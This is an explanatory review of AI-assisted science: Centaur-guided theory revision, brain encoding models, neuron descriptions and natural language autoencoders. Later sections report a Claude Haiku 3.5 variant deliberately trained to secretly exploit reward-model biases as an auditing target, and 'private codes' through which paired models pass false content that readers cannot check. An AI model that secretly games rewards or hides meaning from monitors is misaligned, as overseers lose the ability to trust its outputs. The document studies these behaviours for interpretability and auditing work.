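If a readable theory predicts people badly, it may be missing something, or the people may just be hard to predict. Scientific regret minimization, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020, uses an accurate predictor to find out which. With Centaur as the predictor, researchers calculate for each trial

gap = log p(Centaur) − log p(readable model)

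where each p is again the probability of the choice the person made. Suppose someone chose product B. If Centaur gave that choice 90% and the readable model gave it 40%, the gap is ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 0.81. The choice was apparently predictable, and the theory missed the reason. If both gave it 50%, the gap is zero and the person may simply have picked at random.

This can expose failures that are hidden in the raw data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game 4-in-a-row, which revealed systematic errors in a theory of how people plan their moves. But few experiments have that much data. Someone also has to study the trials with large gaps until they find a pattern, which *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) calls the "method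 of staring".

### A loop that revises the theory

Binz and Rmus's group wanted to remove both obstacles. Centaur supplies the predictions without a new dataset, and a language model does the inspection that researchers had done by eye. The Centaur paper had already included a case study of how the model might guide theory-building, and the 2025 work automates that process.

In the experiment, participants judged which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts each approved or disapproved of each product. Participants knew each expert's validity (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%), which is how often the expert is right when approving only one of the two products. Each participant made 96 choices, and none of those in the analysis were in Centaur's training data.

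The loop started from one of three standard theories, each a short program that gives every product a total value V by adding up the weights of the experts who approve of it. The probability of choosing B is then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V_B − V_A)))

where β, fitted separately to each participant, sets how consistently the person picks the higher total. The theories differ only in the weights. Suppose the best expert approves only of A and the other three approve only of B.

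| Starting theory | Weights of the four experts | Total for A | Total for B | Favoured product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | A |
| Weighted additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | B |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | B |

Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. Fit the current program to each participant's choices.
2. Calculate the gap for every trial and keep the trials where it is at least 0.05.
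3. Give those trials, the program and a short description of the experiment to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and ask for a better program.

The prompt tells Qwen3 not to write anything except the program, so the resulting theory consists entirely of code. Binz and colleagues ran the loop for five rounds, ten times from each starting theory. They scored the results with the Akaike information criterion,

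AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability the model gives to all of a participant's choices together. Lower is better, and a model that gave every one of the 96 choices a probability of 50% would score about 133. Centaur scored 72.5. After five rounds the revised programs averaged 80.7, and the best reached 71.7. The fit improved for every participant.

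One of the best programs increases the weight of the most reliable expert, an idea that appeared in many runs. In the example above, raising the best expert's weight from 0.9 to anything above 2.1, with the other weights unchanged, would reverse the prediction of the weighted additive theory. This change lets the program describe people anywhere between trusting one expert and adding up all four. The program is a theory of choice in the ordinary sense because it states what people attend to and how they combine it. The idea is not entirely new, and Binz and colleagues cite Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) for the link between the two strategies.

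#### How close to the ceiling

Binz and colleagues say the discovered models predict people "at noise ceiling", meaning as accurately as any model could, given the randomness in people's choices. But the only ceiling they report is Centaur's score, which their best program beat by 0.8 points. A model shouldn't be able to beat a real ceiling, though the lead is probably too small to mean much.

The comparison is also biased in the programs' favor. Their parameters are fitted to the same choices that determine their scores. The AIC corrects for this by adding two points per parameter, but it doesn't correct for the search that produced the program, and Qwen3 had been given many of those choices before it wrote the final version. The 71.7 is also the best result from 30 runs. Binz and colleagues report no test on people whose choices the loop hadn't used.

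It is also unclear how much Centaur helped. An earlier method, in which a language model writes such programs without guidance from Centaur, had already reached the same score on this task. Researchers could measure Centaur's contribution by running the same loop with randomly chosen trials, or with the trials the current program predicts worst, but Binz and colleagues report neither comparison.

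### What a theory can inherit from its predictor

Centaur's mistakes don't directly enter the theory, because the gap is based on the choice a person actually made. Qwen3 therefore never has to explain a choice that Centaur predicted but nobody made. If someone chose B and Centaur gave B a probability of only 20%, the trial will usually drop out.

The theory still misses any pattern that Centaur misses. When Centaur and the readable program both miss a pattern, the gap between them is about zero, so the trial looks like noise and Qwen3 never receives it.

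The list can also make chance look like a pattern. Suppose people pick at random between two products, A and B, and the program correctly gives each a probability of 50%, but Centaur gives A 60% for no good reason. When someone picks A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, well above the threshold, but when someone picks B, the gap is −0.22 and the trial stays off the list. Qwen3 receives a list in which everyone picks A. A false rule written to fit that list should make the overall score worse, but the prompt contains no scores. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems may require the loop to supply performance figures and examples that the current program gets right.

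Another problem is that Centaur receives everything a participant has chosen so far, while the programs receive only the experts' ratings and a few fitted parameters. If someone tends to repeat the last answer, Centaur can use this habit, and the trials with large gaps will partly reflect it. Qwen3 then has to explain the habit with a formula about experts. How serious this is depends on what information Centaur uses to make its predictions. Critics have tried to find out by altering its input.

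### Does Centaur use the task?

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) raised the concern that Centaur predicts choices mainly from earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) then tested the model on the four tasks where it fits people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always answer "J", and in a third they deleted everything except the participant's choices.

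Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when its instructions were removed or replaced with false ones. It did so on two of the four when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their results only partly support this, because Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison.

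The test with false instructions is also less damaging to Centaur than it seems. Centaur is trained to predict people's choices, not to follow instructions. The session still contained the participant's earlier answers, and if those weren't all "J", they were good evidence that the participant wasn't following the instructions, so a sensible human forecaster would have ignored them too.

Oh and Gobet carried out a broader test, though on smaller relatives of Centaur. They fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101 and measured how much eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, lost when parts of the text were missing:

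information kept = (ln k − score with altered text) / (ln k − score with full text)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. A result of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing. The results are averages over 27 experiments.

| Text given to the model | Information kept |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Generic words in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
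| Only the choices and a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

The small loss without instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. The large loss comes from removing what participants saw and what happened after they chose, so these models evidently use the content of the task. Some of the large loss may instead occur because text full of phrases such as "some points" is unlike anything in the training data. A score below guessing means that the models made confident wrong predictions, which missing information alone would not explain. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a model that only continues a sequence of button presses.

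Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of past trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people judge which of three objects is the odd one out and the trials are independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

Oh and Gobet's results on new kinds of experiment are a more serious problem for automated theory-building. On familiar experiments, the eight models all scored between 0.51 and 0.54, and a reproduction of Centaur fell in the same range. On 18 experiments of unfamiliar kinds, the eight scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary Qwen3 model with no psychological training. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such models as noise ceilings only for the kinds of experiment in their training data. Using Centaur in a regret-minimization loop is appealing because nobody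 has to collect a large dataset first. But without that dataset, a large or small gap on a new kind of experiment could just reflect Centaur's poor predictions.

### The objection that Centaur has no mechanism

Other critics accept Centaur's accuracy but object to calling it a model of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But if someone invented data with that pattern and trained Centaur on it, Centaur would probably predict it well. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

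*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) adds that nobody had subjected Centaur to severe tests, and that it behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) gives two of the critics' examples: Centaur can recall far more digits and react faster than people can. It could predict people well in the experiments it trained on without having a human memory limit.

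Centaur's developers had offered some evidence from response times. People tend to take longer over uncertain choices, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for more of the variation in response times than the uncertainty in the specialised models' predictions did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that any model with accurate choice probabilities would show this, whatever process produced them. That seems right, and it means the response times are not separate evidence about mechanism.

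Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's accuracy is easy to match. They gave five general-purpose language models the two-stage reward task, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). But the general models had access to a file that listed which options would pay off on each trial, which a participant learns only after choosing. Two of the models were retested without the current trial's outcomes and scored 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 for guessing. The researchers also had to estimate probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, and they caution that the scores aren't directly comparable with Centaur's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that other models can easily match Centaur.

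Their structural argument is better. They list four things that, according to research on human learning, a person needs or is limited by in this task, such as updating values after each reward and a working memory of only three or four items. Centaur has one of the four, a way of holding information between the first choice and the reward. Other researchers might list different things, but accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that Centaur has any of them.

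Centaur's developers have since conceded much of this. Orr and colleagues note that the version published in *Nature* in 2025 tempers the preprint's claim about a unified model of cognition. In the automated-loop paper, Binz and colleagues write that highly predictive models offer limited insight into cognitive mechanisms, and they use Centaur only to find trials that a readable theory should be able to explain. The objection doesn't undermine the loop, because a predictor can find those trials without having any mechanism of its own.

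One of Orr and colleagues' complaints does affect the loop. People did the original experiments with pictures, timers and keys, while Centaur receives a written transcript, and nobody had checked whether people given the transcripts behave as they do in the original experiments. If a choice depends on something the transcript omits, such as how briefly a picture appeared, Centaur will treat its effect as noise, and the theory will miss it too.

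### From a brain predictor to a phrase

Neuroscientists who study language have a similar problem. Functional MRI estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers can predict a voxel's response to a story by running the story through a language model and taking a weighted sum of the model's activations. These predictors, called encoding models, are often very accurate, but researchers can't tell what a voxel responds to by looking at thousands of weights.

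Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, developed a way to turn the weights into a short phrase and then test it. Three people each listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model to every voxel. To write an explanation for one voxel, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the encoding model on a large catalogue of one- to three-word phrases and collect the ones with the highest predicted responses.
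2. A language model summarises these in a few words, such as "food preparation".
3. The language model writes sentences that fit each candidate summary, and the researchers check that the encoding model predicts a strong response to them.

At this point the phrase only explains what raises the encoding model's output, and the model may be wrong about the brain. To test whether the phrase also explains the voxel's response, the researchers had a language model write new stories, with each paragraph focused on one voxel's phrase. The same three people then read the stories in the scanner. If "food preparation" is right, the voxel should respond more strongly to the paragraph about cooking than to the rest of the story. A match can't depend on the sound of the words, because the participants had listened to the original stories but read the new ones.

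#### Single voxels

The researchers chose 17 well-predicted voxels in each person, 51 in total. Of these, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with the researchers' estimate of a maximum expected increase of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The increase was statistically significant in each of the three people.

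Some of the 41 phrases may be wrong, because a voxel with a useless phrase would still show some increase about half the time through noise alone. If the ten voxels that failed are the unlucky half of those with useless phrases, about ten of the 41 may have succeeded by luck, which would leave roughly 30 real successes out of 51.

Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related phrases, such as "directions" and "locations". Antonello and colleagues therefore treat the phrases as hypotheses about what raises a response, not as unique labels. For example, one voxel's phrase was "birthdays", but they doubt that any part of the brain is devoted to birthdays. The voxel more plausibly responds to social gatherings in general. A paragraph about a birthday party would activate it in either case, so a successful test can't show that the phrase is too narrow. Showing that would require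 testing paragraphs about other gatherings, such as weddings and dinner parties.

#### Whole regions

For one participant, the researchers also tested eight brain regions whose functions were fairly well known. All eight responded to their paragraphs, and the phrases mostly agreed with earlier research. For example, the phrase for a region known to respond to bodies was "body parts".

Three of the eight regions respond to places, and each of them also responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. The researchers then looked for phrases that would activate only one of the three. "Location names" worked for the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" for the parahippocampal place area, but "spatial positioning and directions", the phrase for the occipital place area, activated all three. Microsoft Research's announcement, *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and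 experiments*, states that the method distinguished the three regions, but the paper reports success for only two.

"Unappetizing foods" is a strange result for a region that responds to places. It passed the test and may well identify a real difference between this region and its neighbours, but it is a poor account of what the region does. The search selected for such differences, and a phrase can capture one without describing the region's main function.

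The method worked less consistently when the researchers used it to look for new regions. They divided the prefrontal cortex of two participants into 1,117 small candidate areas and kept the 201 whose explanations were stable. In one person, 47 of 73 areas responded significantly to their paragraphs (64%), but in the other only 21 of 128 did (16%). The successful areas responded to people recognising one another, dialogue, clock times or measurements. Many were in similar places in both participants, which is encouraging, although two people are a small sample.

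Antonello and colleagues also tried to find stories that would activate one part of the brain's "language network" more than the other four parts, but found none. They take this as strong support for the view that the five parts do the same thing. The support would be strong if the method could reliably find a difference wherever one exists, but the result for the occipital place area gives some reason to doubt that it can.

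#### Where the failures came from

A phrase could fail because the language model wrote a bad paragraph, because the phrase misdescribed the encoding model, or because the encoding model misdescribed the brain. The paragraphs matched their phrases well, and how well they matched had almost no relation to success (an average correlation of −0.05). The encoding models also predicted stronger responses to the right paragraphs. Antonello and colleagues therefore conclude that most of the failures came from the encoding models themselves.

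A voxel's encoding model can accurately predict responses to ordinary stories and still be wrong about what drives them, because topics occur together in those stories. Disagreement between predictors was the best warning sign. The researchers built two encoding models for each voxel from different language models and compared how they ranked the phrases in the catalogue. The more the rankings agreed, the more strongly the voxel tended to respond to its paragraph. This is a practical use of the Rashomon effect, in which equally good predictors suggest different explanations, so neither explanation can be relied on. Agreement can't rule out an error shared by both predictors, which were trained on the same recordings.

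### Testing against the predictor or against the world

The brain experiment gives a rough idea of how much a test against the predictor can miss. The phrases had passed a check against the encoding models, and the final paragraphs also raised the models' predicted responses, but ten of the 51 voxels did not respond. Without the second scan, the researchers could not have known which phrases described only the model.

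The theories of product choice have had only the easier kind of test. They are scored on people's real choices, so they have more support than a phrase that has only passed a check against an encoding model. But those choices came from the experiment that the theories were written to fit, and the claim that the theories capture everything predictable about them depends on Centaur. A program can match Centaur's score and still explain the choices incorrectly.

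A new experiment could test the program much as the new stories tested the phrases. Researchers would choose pairs of products for which the revised program and its rivals predict different choices, such as a product backed only by the best expert and a product backed by the other three, and vary how reliable the best expert is. They would then compare new participants' choices with predictions fixed in advance. The program's weights come from validities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, so the researchers would first have to decide what it implies for other values. That decision would show how much of a general theory the program contains.

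## Language models that describe the parts of a network

A neuron in a language model is easier to study than a voxel in the brain. Researchers can record its exact activation on any text and overwrite that activation to see how the output changes. But even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use other language models to describe them.

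### A description for every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the 20 excerpts that activated that neuron most, with the activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then acted as the simulator for the simulation score, predicting the activations from the description alone.

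Most of the descriptions scored poorly. In layer 10, the average was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that is well under 1% of the total, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower for larger models, which is a serious problem for a method that OpenAI hoped to use on its largest ones. Scores rose only slowly as the explainer became more capable, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

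OpenAI listed several reasons why a neuron might be hard to describe. It might respond to many unrelated things (researchers call such a neuron polysemantic), or to a single concept that people have no word for. The descriptions also cover only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and "full stops" would describe both equally well. Because the descriptions only capture a correlation, even a description with a high score might fail on a different kind of text.

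### Checking the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, put these into sentences and recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description.

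The neurons activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions (recall). One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 in one sentence but not to 2003 in another. Within this group of 300, descriptions with higher simulation scores were no more accurate. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so a strong relationship might have been hard to see, but the score clearly can't be used to pick out the reliable descriptions among the highest-scoring ones.

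Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions can score so well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The description leads to a wrong prediction only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of a wrong prediction is about 5 in 1,000, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is false.

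Huang and colleagues then used interventions to test whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If a set of neurons represents the location, copying their activations from a run on "The capital of Italy is" should change the answer to "Rome". They tried such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions usually had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The descriptions did better than chance only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than a simple statistical method that picked the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. No single neuron changed the model's answer in any of the tasks.

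This last finding is weak evidence against the descriptions, because other neurons may do the same job. OpenAI had also never claimed that the descriptions covered a neuron's effects. The comparison with the statistical method is stronger evidence against them, because it shows that neurons with large effects existed and the descriptions didn't lead to them. However, the statistical method had an advantage, because it chose neurons by their activations on the test inputs.

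Huang and colleagues also question whether English is precise enough for these descriptions. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. That would remove the ambiguity but give up the descriptions' main attraction, that anyone can read them.

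### Better units to describe

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, even a better explainer won't produce a good short description of it. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. They started from a random direction, then alternated between having GPT-4 describe it and adjusting the weights to raise the simulation score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 rose from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for these directions. But the procedure selects directions because they are easy to describe, so a high score is not evidence that the model uses them.

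Sparse autoencoders look for directions without using any descriptions. They rest on the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, each as a pair of activations:

snow = (1, 0), Paris = (0, 1), contracts = (0.7, 0.7)

The first neuron activates on both snow and contracts, so neither word alone describes it. The autoencoder's job is to recover the three features from the two activations. It is a small second network that turns the layer's activations h into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

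f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and b. The first part of the loss makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could represent "contracts" with a value of 1, or "snow" and "Paris" with values of 0.7 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the autoencoder will use "contracts". This is usually right if few features are active at once, but it is wrong for a text about snow in Paris.

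*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss doesn't reward features for being readable, and someone still has to label each one afterwards from the text that activates it most. Researchers then usually score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activations, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. Using features instead of neurons therefore deals with polysemantic neurons, but a label can still describe something that merely correlates with what the feature detects.

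### Cheaper scores and explainers that experiment

SASC, the method that recovered 88% of planted descriptions, also simplified the scoring by removing the need to simulate activations token by token. A language model writes text that fits the description, and the score is the unit's average activation on this text minus its average on unrelated text, in standard deviations. SASC was applied to features that a forerunner of sparse autoencoders had found in BERT, an earlier language model. Its descriptions scored higher than human ones, though the scores again fell in later layers. But like the brain experiment with "birthdays", this measure can't show that a description is too narrow.

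A description that is too broad or too narrow usually goes unnoticed until someone tries an input that contradicts it. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by asking GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples, running GPT-2 on them and revising the description to fit the results. MAIA, an agent for image networks from the group behind FIND, can generate an image from a text prompt or edit an existing one, record how a neuron responds and use the result to plan the next experiment. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on beaches, MAIA can remove the dog from an image to check whether the neuron still responds.

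For artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier single-step method, and slightly preferred them to those written by people with the same tools. A more practical test used pictures of dogs whose backgrounds could mislead a classifier. MAIA picked out neurons that responded to one breed whatever the background, and a classifier using only these neurons did better on the test pictures than one using all the neurons. This result is better evidence than the judges' preferences, because a plausible but false description would have led MAIA to pick the wrong neurons.

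### From activations to text and back

Natural language autoencoders describe everything in a layer at a single token, without dividing the layer into units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

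The verbalizer is the explainer. Researchers insert the activations h into its prompt, in the place where the embedding of one token would go, and it writes four or five snippets of text about them. The reconstructor reads only this text and outputs an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

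where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than someone who always guesses the average.

The two models train together. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by small changes to its weights that reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to smaller errors more likely. No one has to supply correct descriptions. This is the method's main appeal, since nobody knows what the correct descriptions are.

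In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at its end, and the verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from the activations. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from this style. Training on the summaries alone gave a fraction of variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

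#### Explanations that led somewhere

Some of these explanations have proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt might have suggested Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

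They also tested the explanations with interventions. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, and about half the time the model ended the couplet with a mouse rhyme. But adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might push the model towards mice whether or not it had planned to write about a rabbit.

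A second experiment addresses this objection. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, and the vector produced from the new text made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result shows less, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may just respond as it would to a prompt in which even numbers were penalised. The experiment would give the same result whether the model's state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards some output. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce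 it through Anthropic's public service.

In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and then trained it to secretly exploit those biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing any of the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The autoencoder's own training text didn't mention the study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so some of the answer may have come from what that model had already learned rather than from the activations. Such text might still help an auditor, but it would not explain the activations.

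#### False details

The explanations also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims against the text. They found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked against the text. The researchers advise users to read for themes and to confirm anything important by another method. In the Russian case, the training data provided that confirmation.

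### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

One way a false statement can survive training is by giving a detail that the activations don't record. Suppose they record that a passage is about a Korean king, but not which one. A name can't help reconstruct the activations, so the reconstructor learns to give much the same output for any name. Training then doesn't penalize the verbalizer for naming the wrong king.

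A false statement can also improve the reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "King Sejong" whenever the passage is about taxes and "King Jungjong" whenever it is about a trial, even though neither king appears in any of the passages. The reconstructor trains on these texts, so it can learn to use the names to tell taxes from trials. Training will then preserve the names because they improve the reconstruction.

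Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. The text given to the reconstructor only has to single out the right activations, and a false text can do that, just as a false nickname can single out the right person.

#### Claims that make no difference

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The test changes one claim in an explanation to a false alternative and runs both versions through the reconstructor:

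grounding of a claim = reconstruction quality with the original claim − quality with the altered claim

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. The explanations as a whole reconstructed well, averaging 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. Paraphrasing the text hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

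Some of those 98% of claims may still be true, because a true claim can make no difference to the reconstruction. When Dingeto tried the test on topics that the activations were known to contain, it detected only 28% of them, so the real share of grounded claims is probably several times higher than measured. Even so, a high reconstruction score is little reason to trust a specific claim, because the score would usually be about the same if the claim were false.

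*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result from a different experiment, in which a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with rival texts. The model ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it ranked the true account higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reconstruction is therefore excellent evidence that a text belongs to a particular activation, but very weak evidence that everything in the text is true.

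#### Private codes

Dingeto also looked for false statements that help the reconstruction. This requires knowing exactly what the activations contain, so these experiments used small models and artificial texts made by filling the gaps in a template, such as a story or a marketplace scene. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false words that the reconstruction depended on. In one marketplace run, the code occupied a gap whose content the model hadn't yet read, so the verbalizer could not have been reporting that content.

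To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of claims in the affected gaps that were grounded fell from 53%–89% to 8%–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Anthropic had found little evidence of hidden codes in its own autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. That is good evidence against a code in the exact wording or the order of the snippets. It is much weaker evidence against Dingeto's kind of code, which is carried by the false content, because all of these changes preserve that content. For example, a careful translation of "the passage names King Sejong" still names King Sejong. Swapping the reconstructor would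 be a better test for the Claude models.

It isn't clear how far the artificial result applies to real language models. Dingeto's audit of the Qwen autoencoder mainly found evidence of claims that have no effect on the reconstruction, rather than codes. The closest thing to a code outside the artificial texts appeared in Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, where 48% of the words that the verbalizer attributed to the passage were grounded and 6% were true. Most of Dingeto's experiments also used a single training run, and none involved a model close to the size of Claude.

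### Attempts to make the explanations more accurate

Dingeto's own remedy changes how the model under study is trained. During training, linear probes predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count towards its loss, so the model learns to keep those facts readable. On the artificial texts, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, the share of the verbalizer's words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, so most were still wrong. A separate probe was much better at telling true claims from false ones, ranking the true one higher about 96% of the time.

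Using the remedy on a finished model requires further training, and it covers only facts chosen in advance. On words outside that selection, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. The chosen facts may also have little to do with the model's behaviour, since altering the relevant activations barely changed its output. Anyone who already knows which facts to check can train a probe and doesn't need the verbalizer, which was meant to bring up things nobody had thought to ask about.

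Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, blames the reward. The usual reconstructor outputs one best guess, and different sets of possible activations can have the same best guess and the same error. For example, if an activation is −1 or 1 with equal chances, its average is 0 and guessing 0 gives an expected squared error of 1. Both numbers are the same for an activation that is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 equally often. A text that made clear which case applied would be more informative, but the verbalizer would get no extra reward for it. Chen's Flow-NLA instead models the whole range of activations that fit a text and rewards the verbalizer when the real activation is likely given the text.

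In Chen's experiments on three families of open models, standard training made the explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but added unsupported details. Flow-NLA kept the gain in usefulness and limited the increase in unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count.

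#### Rewarding true claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from Anthropic. Mossing is at Anthropic and worked on both the GPT-2 neuron descriptions and the original autoencoders. The paper doesn't cite Dingeto's, but it addresses the same weakness. Working with Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward in which Claude Opus 4.8 checks the explanation's claims against the passage and several likely continuations.

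Applying this reward throughout training taught the verbalizer to be vague. For example, "Korean cultural lunch events" at a named university became an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only for the last 50 rounds of training, after 500 without it, made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little added vagueness. But under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, because the judge can't check them. An auditor wants the autoencoder mainly for those claims, and nobody has shown that training a verbalizer to be accurate about the passage also makes it more accurate about the model's inner state.

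Bazzani and Mossing also built tests closer to an auditor's work. One covers facts that Qwen3-8B seems to detect but can't report well, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the essay itself. The explanations therefore contain real information despite their false details, although a trained verbalizer may have inferred some of that information itself.

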